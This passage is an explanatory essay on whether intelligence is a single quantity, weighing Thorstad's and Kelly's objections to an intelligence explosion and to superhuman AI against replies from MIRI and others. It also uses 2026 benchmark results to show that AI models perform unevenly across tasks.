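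Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, in a statement quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Every tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence. Like the slow series without a ceiling, intelligence would have no upper limit, but ten more steps would take ten billion times the resources. Altman also claims that the economic value of each step rises very steeply. The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps.

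### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a single quantity and that machines could come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

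Even rapid growth can fall short of an explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's much faster model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model of world population fitted past growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and the projections he cites show the population levelling off at about 11 billion.

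One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed to keep that pace increased 18-fold. Thorstad thinks putting machines in charge of the research wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

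Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks could limit improvement. If nine tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing but the last tenth can't shrink at all, the program becomes only ten times as fast. Similarly, if a research project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for a test to finish, researchers who thought infinitely fast would still need 10 days. Some methods, such as search algorithms, may already be close to the best possible, and new factories and power stations take time to build.

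### Replies to Thorstad

The strongest reply is that although ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers would grow too. In the past, better chips did not produce more chip designers, but if AI systems did the research, better chips could run more of them or run them faster.

Thorstad's own figures show how much this could matter. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed rose 18-fold, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Suppose every doubling of chip capacity also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each later doubling then takes 14 percent more work but has twice the workforce, so it takes 57 percent as long as the one before. The first would take two years, the second 1.14 years and the third about eight months. Progress would speed up even though ideas were getting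 harder to find. If each doubling instead took four times as much research as the last, it would take twice as long even with twice as many researchers, and progress would slow.

Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, but replies that even a small decline adds up over many rounds of improvement. The decline did add up over 21 doublings of chip density, with returns falling by a factor of 18, but a workforce that doubled each time would have grown by a factor of about two million.

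But the calculation also shows why his point about bottlenecks is important. If each doubling took 57 percent as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into less than five years, which is physically impossible. Something else, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, would limit progress well before then. The 14 percent is also an average over four decades, and the work could get much harder as transistors approach the size of atoms. Many of the forecasters Thorstad cites expected the regular doubling to end in the 2020s or thought it already had.

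Bottlenecks don't settle how far improvement could go, either. A tenfold increase in a project's speed is still a large gain, and researchers can sometimes find a method that avoids a slow step. Thorstad describes limits on the speed of growth, which need not take effect at any particular level of ability. To show that machines will stop near the human level, a critic would have to identify a bottleneck that takes effect there.

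These replies don't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, since a weak argument against one can still have a true conclusion. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky similarly examined Chollet's arguments against an explosion without trying to make the whole case for one.

Both sides also have a problem with measurement. Thorstad defines relative growth so that going from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 counts as the same growth as going from 2 to 4. That makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, which neither IQ nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has. Transistor counts and program speeds do have a true zero, so claims about exponential growth are much clearer for computing power than for intelligence.

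Slow growth would also be compatible with the brain-size argument, which is that machines can far exceed human intelligence, not that they will do so within months. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes a little beyond what is known. If intelligence could be measured this way, a machine that began at the human level and improved by 2 percent a year would be about seven times as intelligent after a century.

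## Whether the case for superhuman AI needs a single quantity

The brain-size argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity if we drop some of its most striking claims. Some critics argue that because intelligence isn't a single quantity, "more intelligent than people" means nothing and superhuman AI is a confused idea. This objection would defeat premise 4 as currently stated.

### The case against a single scale

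Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticized the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He wrote that most technical people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines about to climb past them. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, dolphin, horse, squirrel and octopus on such a ladder. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other mental tasks.

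Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything a body does. He thinks the same will be true of minds because, like Hoel, he expects trade-offs to favour specialists.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a narrower objection. Bostrom's equations for how fast a machine might improve treat intelligence as a number. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that parts of the case depend on it, especially the claim that machines would go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis agreed that a mouse is much further from a person than a village idiot is from Einstein, but that doesn't mean engineers would cross the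 second gap faster, because the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional are rare and scientists know less about them.

The most careful version comes from the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and nothing determines how to divide them into types or how much each type should count. Anyone can invent a formula that combines them into one score, but an equally reasonable formula will give a very different result.

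Suppose a person scores 60 at mathematics and 80 at understanding what is happening in a picture, while a machine scores 95 and 40. If mathematics counts for 70 percent of the total, the machine wins by 78.5 to 66. If it counts for 30 percent, the person wins by 74 to 56.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field. A program that recognises images well might still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So we can't infer much about a machine's other abilities from one absurd error or one excellent result, such as a high score on an IQ test.

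They also rely on Howard Gardner's view that different mental abilities correlate poorly. This is the weakest part of their case, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. But correlations between abilities among people don't determine how much each ability should count when we compare a person with a machine, so their main argument still holds.

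### How one mind can be better without a scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all four, and is therefore a better player however much each skill counts. Likewise, if the machine in the earlier example scored 95 at mathematics and 85 at understanding pictures, it would beat the person under any weighting.

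A reader objected in the comments that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but not which abilities make up intelligence. Being ahead on every ability gets harder as the list of abilities grows. Even people don't easily beat chimpanzees at everything. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people later matched the chimpanzee after practising the task.

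Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison with chimpanzees in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Citing Davis, they grant that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but reply that the same is true of animal intelligence, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since "smarter than chimpanzees" clearly means something. But it doesn't show that a similar gap is possible above humans, and Vinding and Deutsch give reasons to doubt that it is.

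MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) defends Bostrom against Davis. It points out that Bostrom described his equations as illustrations and wrote that a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. He had also imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and concluded, in agreement with his critics, that we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be good at IQ tests and little else.

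A vague quantity can still be useful. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to others. He predicts that if enough people learn to write, society's knowledge will grow faster and faster. He would have been roughly right, even though knowledge has no unit and he couldn't have said when the growth would come or what people would discover.

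MIRI and Davis also disagree about speed. Davis argued that running a machine faster only saves time, since a machine a tenth as fast could do the same work given ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time could be an enormous advantage. Speed can be measured in ordinary units, so this argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But MIRI accepted that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the time and resources to build it might matter more than how fast anyone could think.

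### The brain-size argument restated

Without a single quantity, the argument could run as follows:

1. Biology limits the size, speed, memory and lifespan of human minds.
2. These limits hold back some of the abilities that matter.
3. Machines can escape these limits without soon meeting others that are just as tight.
4. It is possible to be much better than people at these abilities, and machines can have enough of them at once.

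Conclusion: machines can exceed people at every ability that matters, or at enough of them to win.

The first half of the conclusion is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind to be far ahead of humans in virtually all domains of interest but doesn't require combining its performance across them into a single score. The second half is easier to satisfy, but what counts as a "win" depends on the contest. A software company can lose its customers to a rival that uses AI, even if that AI can't do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

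The contest also determines how much each ability counts. Customers who want reliable, cheap software give programming a lot of weight and shirt-folding none. This avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, because nobody has to claim that the weights are right for every purpose. But winning one contest doesn't make a machine more intelligent in general.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a similar way to evaluate AI models. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks. For n tasks, this is

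generality = q_1 × f_1 + q_2 × f_2 + … + q_n × f_n

where f is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the task comes up. The formula doesn't assume that one underlying intelligence produces the scores. But it needs the probabilities, which would be very different for a hospital and a law firm. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can mislead, since two models can have the same one even if the first fails only at trivial tasks and the second only at the hardest.

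The restated argument still needs evidence for its other premises, separately for each ability. A small working memory may limit how many facts a scientist can combine, but no biological limit stops people from playing noughts and crosses perfectly. Kelly's trade-offs could also be a problem if a single system had to do everything.

If intelligence is not a single quantity, the claims most weakened are those about its exponential growth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of such growth needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and without a scale there is nothing to plot. Claims about the growth of computing power are unaffected. Kelly wrote in 2017 that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not.

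If intelligence is not a single quantity, the argument also needs separate evidence for each ability. If it were, a machine that could prove theorems no person could prove would probably be a better negotiator than people too.

An intelligence explosion is still possible without a single scale of intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a version of Good's argument, quoted by MIRI, that replaces intelligence with programming ability. If programming ability correlates with particular reasoning abilities, those should improve as well. The argument then depends on that correlation instead of a single quantity. Today's benchmark scores do correlate, but in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, a machine could still improve its own programming ability without improving its other abilities.

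### When one weak ability holds back the rest

How many abilities a machine needs in order to win depends on how they combine. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours. A machine can do 90 hours of the work 100 times faster, in 54 minutes, but the other 10 hours still take 10 hours. The whole job takes 10.9 hours, so it goes only about 9 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is 0.9 and s is 100, which gives 9.2. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad uses the same reasoning against an intelligence explosion.

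Making the fast part another ten times faster, by raising s from 100 to 1,000, increases the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Leaving s at 100 and doing the slow part in five hours instead of ten increases it to 17. The slow part might be an experiment or a decision that only a person is allowed to make. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that progress is slow only for lack of intelligence. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because scientists haven't yet done the necessary experiments.

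A weak ability can also make a whole project fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents at the company, working alone, succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the others, agents would complete about 7 percent of projects alone. Perfect monitoring would raise this to 9 percent, but doubling the success rate for writing code would raise it to 14 percent. Process overlap theory combines human abilities in the same way, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

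In other work, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a program can check every attempt reliably. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. A mathematician who made one careful attempt with a 50 percent chance of success would be far more reliable per attempt, but less likely to end up with a proof.

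People can also rearrange work so that a machine's weaknesses matter less. A horse can cross rough ground and find its own way round a hole, and early cars could do neither. Cars replaced horses anyway, because they were faster and people built roads for them. Similarly, a machine that is worse than people at part of a job may still take over the rest if an employer can drop that part or pay a person to do it.

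### Uneven performance in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and a project counts as a success only if the agent's version is at least as good.

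In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of projects, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

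A sixteenfold rise in score over 13 months could come from much smaller improvements in ability. If each project had ten parts and the agent had to get all of them right, raising its success rate on each part from 70 to 92 percent would raise the share of finished projects from 3 to 43 percent. So an agent with a low score may already do most parts of a project well.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how a staff member, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI in February, and the AI failed all of them. By October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the standards Epoch AI sets for people.

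A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models fully met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a single number based on benchmarks did not reflect the 17-point difference in how well they did this work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

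Models also still make mistakes that a child might not. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt. The average for those five fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question.

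Part of that fall is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right 89 percent of the time, and 50 in a row only 22 percent. For a job with 50 steps, that could be a serious weakness unless the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

The exam probably understates how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers based it on questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Questions that depended on seeing accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

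One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a similar mixture. From a single request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small USB keyboard that had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. The article calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. It adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors, though this is truer of text than of pictures.

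AI can improve quickly and still fall short of forecasts, so the same figures can look impressive or disappointing depending on the comparison. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

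### Realist and pluralist readings

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about what they mean for superhuman AI. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many such disputes to two views of intelligence, though it stresses that many researchers mix the two.

Realists think intelligence is one capacity that every mind has to some degree, so a dolphin, a person and a machine can be compared on it. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular creature and its surroundings. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far it has walked and in which direction. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists therefore see no point in ranking the ant against an animal that navigates by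 landmarks. Realists reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route with limited information.

The two views lead to opposite readings of the evidence:

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve at many tasks as they grow | one general ability is increasing | developers are getting better at passing tests that people designed |
| The best score on freelance projects rises from 2.5 to 41.3 percent | machines are approaching human-level general ability | machines are getting better at this kind of project |
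| Models miscount the mugs in a picture | a fault that more data or better engineering will fix | a sign that machines process pictures in a fundamentally different way |

Each side can explain both the successes and the failures, so another high score or silly mistake is unlikely to change anyone's mind. But the two views suggest different predictions, much like Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds. Realists should expect general improvements to help even with tasks that developers never worked on, while pluralists should expect new kinds of task to keep revealing new weaknesses.

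The results of Humanity's First Exam slightly favour the pluralists, because longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. But a realist can answer that longer reasoning can't make up for poor visual perception. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index slightly favours the realists, since the projects come from many fields, though developers may have worked on each field separately.

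Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem. If any way of thinking that suits a creature's surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling something intelligent explains nothing. They suggest that pluralists could instead compare narrower properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others.

That comparison is enough for the restated argument. A pluralist can deny that any machine will ever be "more intelligent than people" and still expect one to outdo humans at programming, research and persuasion. Realists and pluralists would then agree that the machine could beat people, but disagree about what to call it.
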